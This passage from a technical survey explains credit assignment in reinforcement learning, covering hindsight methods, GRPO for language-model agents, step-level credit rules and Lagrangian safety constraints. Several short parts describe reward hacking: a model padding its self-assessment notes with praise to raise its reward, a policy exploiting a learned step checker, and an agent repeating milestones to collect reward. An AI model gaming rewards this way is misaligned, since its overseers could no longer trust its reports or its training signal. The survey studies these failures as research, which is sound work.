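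*Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) adds the assumption that similar steps earn similar rewards. It models the reward function with a *Gaussian process*, which is a probability distribution over functions. The process's kernel sets how strongly the rewards of two state-action pairs are correlated, and this correlation falls as the pairs get further apart. For each step, the method subtracts the estimated rewards of all the other steps from the label and treats the remainder as a noisy observation of that step's reward. If a four-step episode has a label of 3 and each step's estimated reward is 0.5, the remainder is 1.5 for every step.

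These remainders contain no more information than the label. Each one exceeds its step's current estimate by the same amount (here, 1), the error in the predicted total. The kernel determines how the correction is divided among the steps. If two of three steps have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is uncorrelated with them, each of the correlated steps gets about half as much correction as the third, ignoring noise. If all steps are uncorrelated and the observations have no noise, the method reduces to ordinary least squares.

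On four MuJoCo tasks with five runs each, Xiao and Yu's method beat randomised decomposition, uniform redistribution, and training on the raw final reward. The gain was largest on HalfCheetah, where rewards at consecutive steps are strongly correlated. The best kernel differed between tasks, and the smoothest one did well on three but came last on Walker2d. Xiao and Yu tested only these four tasks because the correlation assumption does not suit every MuJoCo task, so the results don't show how the method performs when the assumption fails. The computation needed to fit the Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the episode length.

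### Judging an action after seeing the outcome

Pignatelli and colleagues classify methods that look back from a known outcome separately from those that decompose the return. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) compares the probability that the policy takes an action in a given state with the probability that it took that action, given that a particular outcome followed. If the two probabilities are equal, the action was irrelevant to that outcome.

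For a success-or-failure label, Bayes' rule connects this comparison with the chance of success:

P(action | success) / P(action) = P(success | action) / P(success),

where every probability is for the same starting state. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, use this form for tasks with a final goal. Suppose an action raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6, and the policy takes it a quarter of the time. In 1,000 visits to the state, the expected counts are:

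| | Success | Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Does something else | 150 | 600 | 750 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The action occurs in 25% of all episodes and 50% of the successful ones, a ratio of 2. This equals the success rate with the action divided by the overall success rate, 0.6/0.3. The action's true advantage is the difference between those two rates, 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

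REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.3 gives the action a credit of 0.7 after a success and −0.3 after a failure. A method from Harutyunyan and colleagues multiplies the return by 1 − 1/ratio, which gives 0.5 after a success and 0 after a failure. Both methods give an average credit of 0.3 over the episodes that contain the action, but the variance is 0.24 with REINFORCE and 0.06 with the second method.

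This fourfold reduction assumes that the learner already knows the ratio, in which case it could also calculate the advantage directly, as 0.3 × (2 − 1). The method is useful only if the probability of an action given the outcome is easier to learn than the action's value. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that it often is, because there are usually far fewer possible actions than states, and a given outcome may have only a few plausible causes. But *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) notes that the true probabilities usually have to be estimated, and *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning them efficiently from limited data as an open problem.

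When rewards arrive during the episode, a second version weights each later reward by the ratio for the state in which it arrived:

value of action a = immediate reward + average of Σ [P(a | later state) / P(a)] × later reward.

The average includes episodes in which the learner took an action other than a, so one episode can update every available action. In a small test, each state in a chain offered a shortcut to the goal that the policy rarely took. Ordinary estimates of the shortcut's advantage were poor because few episodes contained it, while the hindsight method could also use episodes without it.

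Results depend heavily on which outcome the method conditions on. In another test, the first decision determined the final reward, and a series of identical-looking states with noisy rewards followed. Conditioning on later states handled the noise best. Conditioning on the total return did no better than an ordinary policy gradient, because the method had to learn the distribution of the noise. But in a one-decision task that hid the resulting state, conditioning on the state failed, while conditioning on the return still helped. All of these tests were tiny. Hindsight ratios have since been used to train language-model agents on ALFWorld. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) improved on GRPO by 13.8 percentage points, and Zhu and colleagues improved on it by up to 24.6.

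### Would the outcome have happened anyway?

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) developed the idea into *counterfactual contribution analysis*. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), which compares credit methods on five properties, includes their coefficient:

contribution = P(outcome | state, action) / P(outcome | state) − 1.

In the example above, the coefficient for success is 1. A coefficient is 0 for an action that makes no difference and −1 for one that makes the outcome impossible.

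Describing an outcome in too much detail makes irrelevant actions look important. Suppose a delivery robot picks a red or a blue bag at random, and the colour has no effect on whether the parcel arrives. If the final state includes the bag, a red bag there shows that the robot chose red. The coefficient is then 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 for red and −1 for blue, so the chosen colour gets credit for every successful delivery. These errors cancel over many episodes, but the updates are as noisy as those of REINFORCE without a baseline. A language model has this problem at every token if the outcome is its final state, which contains the whole text.

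Exact rewards can mislead in the same way. If the reward is a delivery time measured to a hundredth of a second, a value may occur only once in the data and so identify the episode and all its actions. Meulemans and colleagues instead describe the outcome by the features that determine its reward, such as whether the parcel arrived. A description that leaves out too much gives biased credit, for example if it doesn't distinguish broken parcels from intact ones when broken ones earn less.

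Hindsight can also improve the baseline. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) subtracts a baseline that depends on later events, such as the traffic a robot met. This removes luck from the return, and the gradient stays correct on average as long as those events reveal nothing about the action being evaluated.

### Many assignments fit the same labels

Final labels do not determine a unique set of step rewards, even with unlimited data. Any potential function produces another set with the same total for every episode, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state. Two sensible credit rules can also disagree, so it would be a mistake to treat either one's numbers as each step's true contribution. Suppose an episode succeeds only if four two-way choices are all right. RUDDER credits each choice with the change in expected return, which under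 random play gives the choices in a successful episode 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Zhu and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the hindsight ratio, which gives all four equal credit because each right choice doubles the chance of success.

A learner can improve its policy without knowing whether per-step credit can be recovered from final labels. For a given policy, each action in a given state has only one advantage value, and potential-based shaping doesn't change it. So per-step credit has a definite meaning if it compares an action with the policy's alternatives in the same state.

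Limited data cause more serious ambiguity. Ren and colleagues call return decomposition "ill-posed" in practice because there are far fewer labels than steps, and some rewards that fit the labels well are of little use for training. They address this with the variance penalty, and Xiao and Yu use the kernel. Both methods rely on assumptions to choose among the rewards that fit the labels. In the earlier example, the two-step recordings contained only AA and BB, all labelled 1. The variance penalty favours a reward of 0.5 for every choice, which predicts a return of 1 for AB, although the true return is either 2 or 0.

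### When correlation passes for contribution

A return predictor learns which events precede success, whether or not they cause it. Suppose half the recordings come from an expert who succeeds 80% of the time and half from a novice who succeeds 20% of the time. The expert always starts by pressing a button that does nothing, and the novice never presses it. A predictor would raise its forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 after a press, so RUDDER would reward the press with 0.3. The hindsight ratio would be 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. More recordings from the same two people would make these false estimates more precise but would not correct them.

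The error arises because pressing the button is correlated with who is acting. If one policy produced all the recordings and chose its actions at random given the full current state, its choice in that state would be unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome, so a difference in outcomes would be the action's effect. A learner can therefore avoid the error by randomising its own actions and comparing episodes from the same state. The error is more likely when the learner uses logs pooled from several policies, or when its state description omits something that influenced the choice.

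Some of the methods also limit the damage from false credit, because they preserve each episode's total.

| Method | What it relies on | Do the totals still match the labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | A designer's estimate of future return | Yes, apart from a constant for the starting state |
| RUDDER | A network that predicts the return from the episode so far | Yes, because of the final correction |
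| Randomised decomposition | A label that is roughly a sum, with similar rewards across steps | Only as well as the model fits |
| Gaussian-process redistribution | A label that is roughly a sum, with similar rewards for similar steps | Only as well as the model fits |

Under RUDDER, a novice who presses the button receives the 0.3 immediately, but if the attempt fails, later rewards and the final correction cancel it. The new rewards therefore still add up to the true label. RUDDER's fastest variant uses only the immediate reward, so errors in its predictions are not corrected this way. The two regression methods replace the label with their estimates and have no correction term.

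### When the policy changes

Credit estimates also become outdated as the policy improves. Under random play, a wrong first choice in the four-step all-success task lowers the chance of success by only 0.0625, because the episode would probably have failed anyway. Once the policy is right 90% of the time at each step, the same mistake lowers the chance by 0.66. A predictor trained only on the random-play episodes would underestimate this drop by a factor of about ten.

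Regression methods are less vulnerable to this problem, because a true step reward doesn't depend on the policy. They can still fail in unfamiliar states, where no training data constrains the network's estimates. Training a policy to maximise those estimates steers it towards states where they are too high.

The usual response is to keep retraining the reward model. RUDDER and randomised decomposition both alternate between collecting new episodes, updating the reward model and improving the policy, so the new episodes' labels can expose an overestimate. This works only if the policy visits the places where the model is wrong. In Chen and colleagues' two-step example, the learner that fitted its rewards first never did. An offline learner can't collect new episodes, so it has to rely on pessimism instead, as OPAC does. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that even with RUDDER's continual updates,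 convergence to the best policy is hard to prove, because training can settle at a stable point with a worse policy.

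## Why do final-answer labels work for language models, and where do they fail in long tasks?

The methods in the previous section divide a final label among the steps of an episode. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training language models on mathematics, instead gives every token of an answer the same credit. It works well even when answers run to thousands of tokens, but it works less well for *agents*, which are language models that act over many turns, for example by searching the web or moving through a simulated house.

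### How GRPO uses a final label

For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and a checker scores each one at the end. GRPO then computes an advantage for answer i,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group),

and applies it to every token of that answer. The group average does the job of a baseline, so there is no need to train a critic, which for a language model can be about as large as the model itself.

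With pass-or-fail rewards, the formula depends only on how many answers pass. If k of G answers pass, each pass gets √((G − k)/k) and each failure gets −√(k/(G − k)). For a group of eight:

| Answers that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

A rare success or a rare failure has a strong effect on the policy. To keep one batch from changing the policy too much, GRPO divides each token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote it, and stops rewarding further changes once this ratio leaves a narrow range. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sets the limits at 0.8 and 1.28. Many versions of GRPO also penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model.

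Tan and colleagues argue that the group average is a poor baseline for agents because it stays the same while the agent's chance of success changes. Suppose an agent has a 25% chance of success at the start and a 90% chance once it has found the right object. If it succeeds, every action is measured against the 25% baseline, so the routine actions at the end get as much credit as finding the object.

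### When the whole group fails

If every answer in a group fails, every reward equals the group average, so the final labels provide no gradient. Long tasks make this common, for example when an agent must get every step right and cannot undo a mistake.

| Reliability per step | Steps | Chance of success | Groups of eight with no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 7.7% | 53% |
| 95% | 200 | 0.0035% | 99.97% |
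| 99% | 50 | 61% | 0.06% |
| 99% | 200 | 13% | 32% |

At 95% per-step reliability over 200 steps, only about one group in 3,600 contains a success, so the agent must complete roughly 28,500 episodes for each useful group. Larger groups are a poor solution, since a group would need about 20,000 episodes for a 50% chance of at least one success. Raising per-step reliability to 99% multiplies the success rate by about 3,800.

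Even in a useful group, the final label doesn't identify which actions were mistakes. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time and keeps going after a mistake, a failed 50-step episode contains 2.7 mistakes on average, so the update also discourages about 47 correct actions. As with REINFORCE, the learner has to average out this noise over many episodes.

The table overstates the problem for tasks in which an agent can recover from mistakes. For example, an agent that opens the wrong drawer in a simulated kitchen can usually open another one.

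### Four reasons one label can be enough

**The model already succeeds sometimes.** The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, with GRPO directly on a pretrained model, rewarding only correct final answers and a required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt at AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. At the starting rate, about three in four groups of eight attempts would contain a correct answer if all problems were equally hard. An earlier section explains why the starting success rate matters so much.

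Small models can have this head start on agent tasks too. Before any reinforcement learning, a version of the open model Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters completed 14.8% of tasks in ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, and one with 1.5 billion completed 4.1%. At those rates, all eight attempts in a group would fail 28% of the time for the larger model and 72% for the smaller one. Training can sometimes work even when the measured starting rate is zero. In *SCAD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a hard search benchmark, from zero to 19.4%. The training also covered much easier question sets, which may have supplied the first successes.

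**A program can check the answer.** Final labels for mathematics cost almost nothing, so a learner can make up for their low information content with quantity. Even a search agent, whose episodes are slow and expensive, can collect many: Yin and colleagues used 256 episodes per training step for 115 steps, or nearly 30,000 labels. (A checker of final answers also passes right answers reached by wrong routes, a problem for a later section.)

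**The transitions are known.** When a model writes an answer, the environment adds no randomness, so two answers to the same question differ only because the model chose different tokens. An agent on the live web can get different results from the same search. Yin and colleagues trained their agents on a fixed collection of documents, where the same search always returns the same results.

**A language model can restart from any point in its answer.** GRPO relies on this when it starts every answer in a group from the same question. A learner can also return to the middle of an answer, sample several continuations and use the fraction that succeed to estimate the value of that point. If about half succeed, 25 continuations give a standard error of 10 percentage points. Doing this at each of 50 steps takes 1,250 continuations, which requires a lot of compute but no human labels. An agent that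 has sent an email or placed an order can't return to an earlier point in the same way.

### Labels on steps compared with labels on answers

In 2023, the best evidence favoured labelling the individual steps of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a study from OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used a fixed model based on GPT-4 to write solutions to problems from MATH, a set of hard mathematics questions. They then trained reward models to pick the best of many solutions. The outcome-supervised model learned from 100 solutions per problem, each with a label for its final answer. The process-supervised model learned from about 800,000 labels by people who rated each step as positive, negative or neutral, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

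The raters stopped at the first mistake, so process supervision provides more information than a final-answer label only when the solution is wrong, by also giving the location of that mistake. In a ten-step solution, the location can carry up to 3.3 bits, while a right-or-wrong label carries at most one. Lightman and colleagues argue that the difference is greatest on hard problems, where most solutions contain a mistake and another "wrong" label adds little.

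The process-supervised model scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. It chose correct solutions to 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, well above the outcome-supervised model's share. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions.

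The two training sets differed in size and in how the researchers chose the solutions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues then ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using their large process-supervised model in place of human raters. The smaller models trained on identical solutions, and only the form of the labels differed. Process supervision performed better at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference in final accuracy on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attribute that finding to the study's smaller scale, because in their own results a small amount of process supervision matched a large amount of outcome supervision.

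Their experiment tested how well a reward model chooses among finished solutions and did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote them, so the success of DeepSeek-R1 doesn't contradict their result. A policy that trains on final-answer labels can keep producing new answers and getting new labels, while a reward model has to score answers using what it learned earlier. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps and reported that steps are hard to define and hard to check automatically, and that a policy can exploit a learned model that checks them.

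Newer comparisons involve agents. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model write a short note before each action on whether it was making progress. In the full method, a positive note adds 0.1 to the episode's reward and a negative one subtracts 0.1. They also tested an intermediate version with notes but no reward for them. The table shows success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) and WebShop (finding and buying products in a simulated online shop).

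| Training with GRPO | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 83.6% | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| Notes, without rewards for them | 92.2% | 72.5% | 76.6% |
| Notes, with rewards for them | 95.3% | 75.4% | 80.5% |

About three quarters of the improvement came from writing the notes, which the model could learn to do from final rewards alone. In two smaller models, the share ranged from just under half to almost nine tenths. The rewards for notes don't assign credit to particular steps, because the method adds them to the episode's total before GRPO normalises it. They help mainly by separating episodes that the final reward would rank equally, including those in groups where every episode failed.

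A model that writes notes judging its own work could raise its reward by praising itself. Over a 50-step task, positive notes would add 5 points, while success typically earns 1. Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore gave the notes no weight for the first 40 training steps, and reduced their weight towards zero between training steps 70 and 80.

Wu and colleagues compared final labels with *on-policy distillation*, in which a teacher model scores every token that the student writes. Averaged over 11 question-answering benchmarks, a student trained with distillation answered 38.1% correctly, compared with 36.3% for GRPO with final labels. The teacher reached only 45.6%, so the small gap may reflect the teacher's quality as well as the form of the feedback. Their own method, SCAD, combines the two sources of feedback and did better, averaging 46.1%. It splits an episode into planning and execution.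 Planning decisions get credit or blame for the final result, while execution steps get credit for successes and guidance from the teacher, but no blame for failures.

### What to reward when steps have no labels

Restarts let a learner make its own step labels from final ones. Jia and colleagues analyse two ways to do this, both of which use a reference policy μ to finish the task from many points. One rewards a step with its *Q-value*, the expected final result if μ takes over after that step. The other rewards the step with μ's advantage for it.

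They prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as the step reward without changing which policy is best. Even a poor μ will do. The reason is a known identity, the performance difference lemma, which states that for any policy π,

J(π) − J(μ) = the expected sum of μ's advantages over an episode of π,

where J is the expected return. Since J(μ) is a constant, the policy that collects the most advantage also has the highest return. Estimation errors do limited damage. If the estimated advantages have mean squared error ε on data that cover every policy with coefficient C, the policy that does best on the estimates loses at most 2H√(Cε) in true return.

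Q-values have no such guarantee, and Jia and colleagues prove that they can lead to a worse policy. For example, suppose a model first picks a method for solving a problem and then makes one more choice. The direct method works if the next choice is right and fails otherwise. The routine method works 80% of the time whatever the model chooses next. The reference policy picks each option with equal probability at both steps, so it succeeds 65% of the time.

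| What the model does | True chance of success | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method, then the right choice | 1.0 | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35 |
| Routine method, then either choice | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 |

With Q-values as rewards, the model learns the routine method because the sum counts the same expected success once for every step. With advantages as rewards, each method's total is its true chance of success minus 0.65, so the methods are ranked correctly. Summing Q-values can also encourage padding. At a point where μ would succeed 90% of the time, a sentence that changes nothing earns a reward of 0.9 with Q-values and zero with advantages.

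Even with advantages, the learner still has to consider the whole episode, because the routine method looks better by 0.3 when only the first step is considered. And if μ almost never succeeds from any state, nearly all of its estimated advantages will be zero.

### Dividing an agent's reward among its steps

Extra restarts are often too slow or impossible for agents, so several 2026 methods divide the final reward using only the episodes GRPO has already collected. Many build on GiGPO, a 2025 method by Feng and colleagues. GiGPO looks for states that occur in several episodes of the same group and compares what happened after each action taken there.

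**HCAPO**, from Tan and colleagues, estimates the hindsight ratio described in the previous section. After an episode ends, it shows the model the successful final state and scores each action the model took by the probability the model now assigns to it. It divides each action's score by the average score for the episode, limits the result to a fixed range, and multiplies it by the final reward. If two actions score 0.9 and 0.5 and the average is 0.7, their weights are 1.29 and 0.71. HCAPO then normalises the weighted rewards across the group and adds them to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but drops any negative adjustment in a successful episode.

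HCAPO compares different actions in the same episode, whereas the true hindsight ratio compares the same action with and without knowledge of the outcome. An obvious action, such as walking through the only door, has a probability near 1 with or without that knowledge, so its true ratio is about 1, but HCAPO would give it above-average credit. The method can therefore favour predictable actions over important ones, which may partly explain why its WebShop agents learned to finish in about 5.8 steps rather than 7.8.

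**GraphHCA**, from Zhu and colleagues, needs no extra pass through the model. It merges identical states from a group's eight episodes into one graph and estimates each state's chance of success as

Φ(state) = 0.95 × average of Φ(next state) over the actions observed there,

with Φ equal to 1 at the goal and 0 at a failure. The factor of 0.95 favours shorter routes. A step's credit is the change in the logarithm of Φ. If an agent in the kitchen opens the fridge half the time, reaching a state with Φ = 0.8, and walks to the bedroom half the time, reaching one with Φ = 0.2, the kitchen's own value is 0.475. The fridge earns +0.52 and the bedroom −0.87. Because episodes share states, a failed episode can show that its early steps were good.

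GraphHCA then standardises credit among the actions taken from the same state. With two equally common actions, the credits are always +1 and −1, whether the actions' chances of success are 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.51 and 0.49. The link to the hindsight ratio also holds only if transitions are deterministic, and merging works only if agents revisit the same states.

**GACA**, from *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), mixes GRPO's advantage for the whole episode with GiGPO's advantage for the step. The weights depend on how improbable the model's response was, measured by a score c, which is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens divided by the average for the episode. The step's advantage gets a weight of 0.5 + 0.25c, up to a maximum of 1, and the episode's advantage gets the rest. For an average response (c = 1),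 the step's advantage therefore gets a weight of 0.75. The rationale is that when the model's uncertainty is high, it is choosing among several different actions, so the choice is more likely to matter.

**Self-Credit**, from Yin and colleagues, targets episodes too long for the model's context window. Each time the text reaches about 16,000 tokens, the model replaces it with a summary and cites the few turns it found decisive. Self-Credit then compares these citations across a group of 16 episodes. In a successful episode, it multiplies a cited turn's advantage by 2.5 if at least two successes and no failures cite a similar turn, by 1 if any failure cites one, and by 1.5 otherwise. In a failed episode, it multiplies the advantage by 1.5 if at least two failures and no successes cite a similar turn, and this factor falls to 1 during training. Uncited turns keep their ordinary advantage. Two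 searches count as similar if their results overlap by at least 60%, even if the queries are worded differently.

### How much the methods gain

The table compares each method's reported success rate or accuracy with GRPO's in the same publication. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch test web research.

| Method | Benchmark | Parameters | GRPO | Method | Added computation |
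|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | ALFWorld | 1.5 / 7 billion | 72.8 / 77.6% | 87.0 / 91.4% | 8.3% of training time |
| | WebShop | 1.5 / 7 billion | 56.8 / 66.1% | 68.5 / 73.8% | |
| GraphHCA | ALFWorld | 1.5 / 7 billion | 71.1 / 73.4% | 95.7 / 96.9% | 0.06% of training time |
| | WebShop | 1.5 / 7 billion | 64.1 / 75.4% | 81.3 / 82.4% | |
| | Sokoban | 3 billion | 71.1% | 84.0% | |
| GACA | ALFWorld | 1.5 / 7 billion | 72.8 / 77.6% | 96.9 / 98.2% | 0.02% of training time |
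| | WebShop | 1.5 / 7 billion | 56.8 / 66.1% | 81.0 / 83.6% | |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | 8 / 32 billion | 27.7 / 33.3% | 40.6 / 47.0% | Trained agents take 3 to 3.5 times as many turns |
| | GAIA | Gemma 4 E4B | 34.3% | 39.2% | |
| | xBench-DeepSearch | Gemma 4 E4B | 11.3% | 16.7% | |

These gains are hard to compare because the GRPO baseline varies so much between experiments. With the same 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO scores 73.4% on ALFWorld in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, 77.6% in the figure that Tan and colleagues took from the GiGPO paper, and 83.6% in Wang, Wu and colleagues' runs. This ten-point spread is nearly as large as some of the gains.

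GACA shows how much a borrowed baseline can flatter a method. Measured against the borrowed GRPO figure for the smaller model, it gains 24 points on ALFWorld. But the GACA paper also includes controls trained in the same way:

| Credit used in training | ALFWorld success, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Episode only | 85.9% |
| Step only | 84.6% |
| Equal mixture of the two | 93.1% |
| Mixture adapted to surprise | 96.9% |
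| Same weights, shuffled among the steps | 88.5% |

In a fair comparison, the gain over episode-level credit is about 11 points. Seven come from mixing episode-level and step-level credit equally, and four from adapting the mixture. Step-level credit alone did slightly worse than episode-level credit alone, so finer credit isn't always better. Comparing a step with similar steps elsewhere may rely on very few examples, while the episode's result is at least a correct label for the episode. Shuffling the weights lowered performance by eight points, which is good evidence that surprise is a useful guide to where finer credit helps.

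Even the 96.9% is probably a little high, because it is the best score among evaluations made every five updates in a single training run of 300 updates. The same run was at 92.2% after 150 updates, the length of Zhu and colleagues' runs.

GraphHCA's comparison is cleaner because its GRPO runs used the same training settings. Its gain of more than 20 points on ALFWorld for both model sizes is the strongest result among the four. Replacing the average over observed actions with the best observed outcome reduced success from 95.7% to 90.1%, so it seems useful to know how often a route works, not just whether it can.

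### Longer tasks

ALFWorld allows at most 50 steps, and most of these experiments limit WebShop to 15. Good methods now complete nearly all ALFWorld tasks. Neither benchmark provides much evidence about how an agent would perform over hundreds of steps in an environment where it rarely sees the same state twice.

Yin and colleagues' results suggest that gains on the short benchmarks don't transfer reliably. GiGPO beats GRPO by 13 points on ALFWorld in the figures Tan and colleagues quote for the 7-billion-parameter model. On BrowseComp-Plus, it was 5 points better than GRPO with the 32-billion-parameter model but slightly worse with the 8-billion one, and on GAIA it scored 13.3% to GRPO's 34.3%. Agents keep returning to the same states in a house with a dozen rooms and cupboards, but two agents searching the web hardly ever see exactly the same text, so GiGPO has little to compare.

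Self-Credit did better than GRPO on all three search benchmarks, but its advantage includes the effect of the summaries, which GRPO didn't have. SUPO, which uses summaries but no step-level credit, is a fairer comparison. On BrowseComp-Plus, SUPO scored 32.1% and 36.9% with the two model sizes, and Self-Credit scored 8.5 and 10.1 points higher. The test has only 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions, although the results were fairly stable over three training runs.

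Performance depended heavily on the details of the credit rule. Without the extra penalty for turns cited only in failed attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 40.6% to 26.5%, below SUPO's. The model had learned to keep searching without committing to an answer. Applying the weights to every turn instead of only the cited ones gave 27.7%. Dividing the reward badly can therefore be worse than not dividing it at all, as in GRPO.

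In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the gaps on BrowseComp-Plus were smaller. GRPO scored 19.4%, three other reinforcement learning methods with more structured credit assignment scored between 17.2% and 21.7%, and SCAD scored 23.1%. The standard deviation of GRPO's score across training runs was 4.6 points, so these differences could be mostly chance.

Most of this evidence comes from small open models rather than leading laboratories' own training runs. Yin and colleagues' October 2026 study is a partial exception, since most of its authors work at Meta. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, and they kept the final pass-or-fail reward because step-level supervision is expensive to define and collect. They also cite a 2026 report by Cursor, which makes coding tools, as a precedent for having the model summarise its own work during training. Such summaries address the length of the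 text more than the weakness of the label. In *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu describe a wider move in the same direction as Self-Credit, in which researchers build step-level signals because a single final result is less informative as tasks get longer. They warn that the signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may be based on the same mistaken idea of progress.

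### Rewards at milestones

All four methods divide the final reward, so none of them helps when every attempt in a group fails. HCAPO multiplies a reward of zero, GraphHCA gives every state the same minimum value, and Self-Credit reweights advantages that are all zero. GACA's two advantages are also zero, apart from a small penalty for invalid actions.

BEACON, a method from 2026, adds new information by rewarding an agent at milestones within a task. If a 200-step task has a milestone every 20 steps, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time reaches the first milestone in 36% of episodes, and all eight episodes in a group miss it only 3% of the time. The agent can then master one stretch at a time, as in the curriculum described earlier.

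Someone has to choose the milestones, though, and a program has to recognise them. This is easy in a household task, where picking up the right object is a visible event. It is much harder in open-ended research, where an hour of useful work may show only that an idea doesn't work. An unnecessary milestone also does harm, because it rewards the agent for a detour. If the agent can earn the same milestone more than once, it may keep repeating it to collect the reward, like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle, which rode in circles.

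## How can a safe-or-unsafe label on a whole episode train a constrained policy?

In the tasks described so far, the learner tries to maximise whatever the final label measures. A safety label instead constrains how the policy may earn a separate reward, such as speed or distance covered. The usual way to train under such a constraint requires a cost for every step and a limit on the total, but a labeller who only accepts or rejects whole episodes provides neither.

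### The multiplier as a price

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, start from the constrained Markov decision process defined in the first section, with expected return J, expected total cost J_C and budget b. Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a penalty and maximise

J − λ × (J_C − b),

where λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, a number that is never negative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. Suppose the budget is 25, and a robot can take a shortcut through a crowd that adds 15 points of return but raises the cost from 15 to 45. The shortcut pays as long as λ is below 0.5.

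Training sets the price by trial and error. After each batch of episodes, it updates

λ ← max(0, λ + k × (average cost − b)),

where k is a learning rate. A common algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, combines this rule with the PPO method described earlier. It estimates two advantages for every action, one for reward and one for cost, and uses the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage.

The penalty weight λ can take a long time to adjust. With k = 0.001, the robot's excess cost of 20 raises λ by 0.02 per update, so the robot keeps taking the shortcut for about 25 updates. A real policy also changes gradually, so λ keeps rising while the cost is still coming down, and the policy then stays too cautious until λ falls again. Stooke and colleagues saw such overshoots or oscillations in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. They reduced these swings by making λ respond to the current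 excess and any recent rise in cost, as well as the accumulated excess. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) applies a more elaborate controller from engineering to the same problem, and *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses penalties that stay at zero until the average cost has exceeded the budget.

A label on the whole episode can fit into this scheme directly. The learner could charge a cost of 1 at the end of each episode labeled unsafe and set the budget to the tolerable share of unsafe episodes, say 0.1. But every training episode would then need a label, and in long episodes the final labels would make the cost estimates noisy. TraCeS, the method by Low and colleagues, instead trains a model to predict the label and divides its prediction among the steps.

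### One factor for each step

TraCeS assumes that once an episode has become unacceptable, nothing that happens later can make it acceptable again. The assumption holds for any rule that adds up non-negative costs and rejects the episode when the total passes a limit. It doesn't hold if the labeller judges something that later steps can repair, such as a car's average speed or whether a cleaning robot leaves the room tidy.

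Let qₜ be the predicted chance that the first t steps contain no violation, with q₀ = 1. The prediction for a whole episode is then a product of one factor per step:

q_H = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_H, where fₜ = qₜ / qₜ₋₁.

Every q in between cancels, much as the potentials cancel in potential-based shaping. Because a violation cannot be undone, q can only stay the same or fall, so each factor lies between 0 and 1. A factor near 1 means the step hardly changed the prediction, and a factor near 0 means the step lowered it sharply.

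Here is a four-step episode from a simplified driving task. The last row is the *surrogate cost*, which stands in for the missing cost and equals minus the natural logarithm of the factor.

| | Step 1: keeps lane | Step 2: slows down | Step 3: swerves at speed | Step 4: keeps lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of no violation so far | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Factor | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
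| Surrogate cost | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.39 | 0.00 |

The costs add up to 1.43, which is −log 0.24. The swerve receives most of the *violation credit*, the estimated contribution to the episode being judged unsafe.

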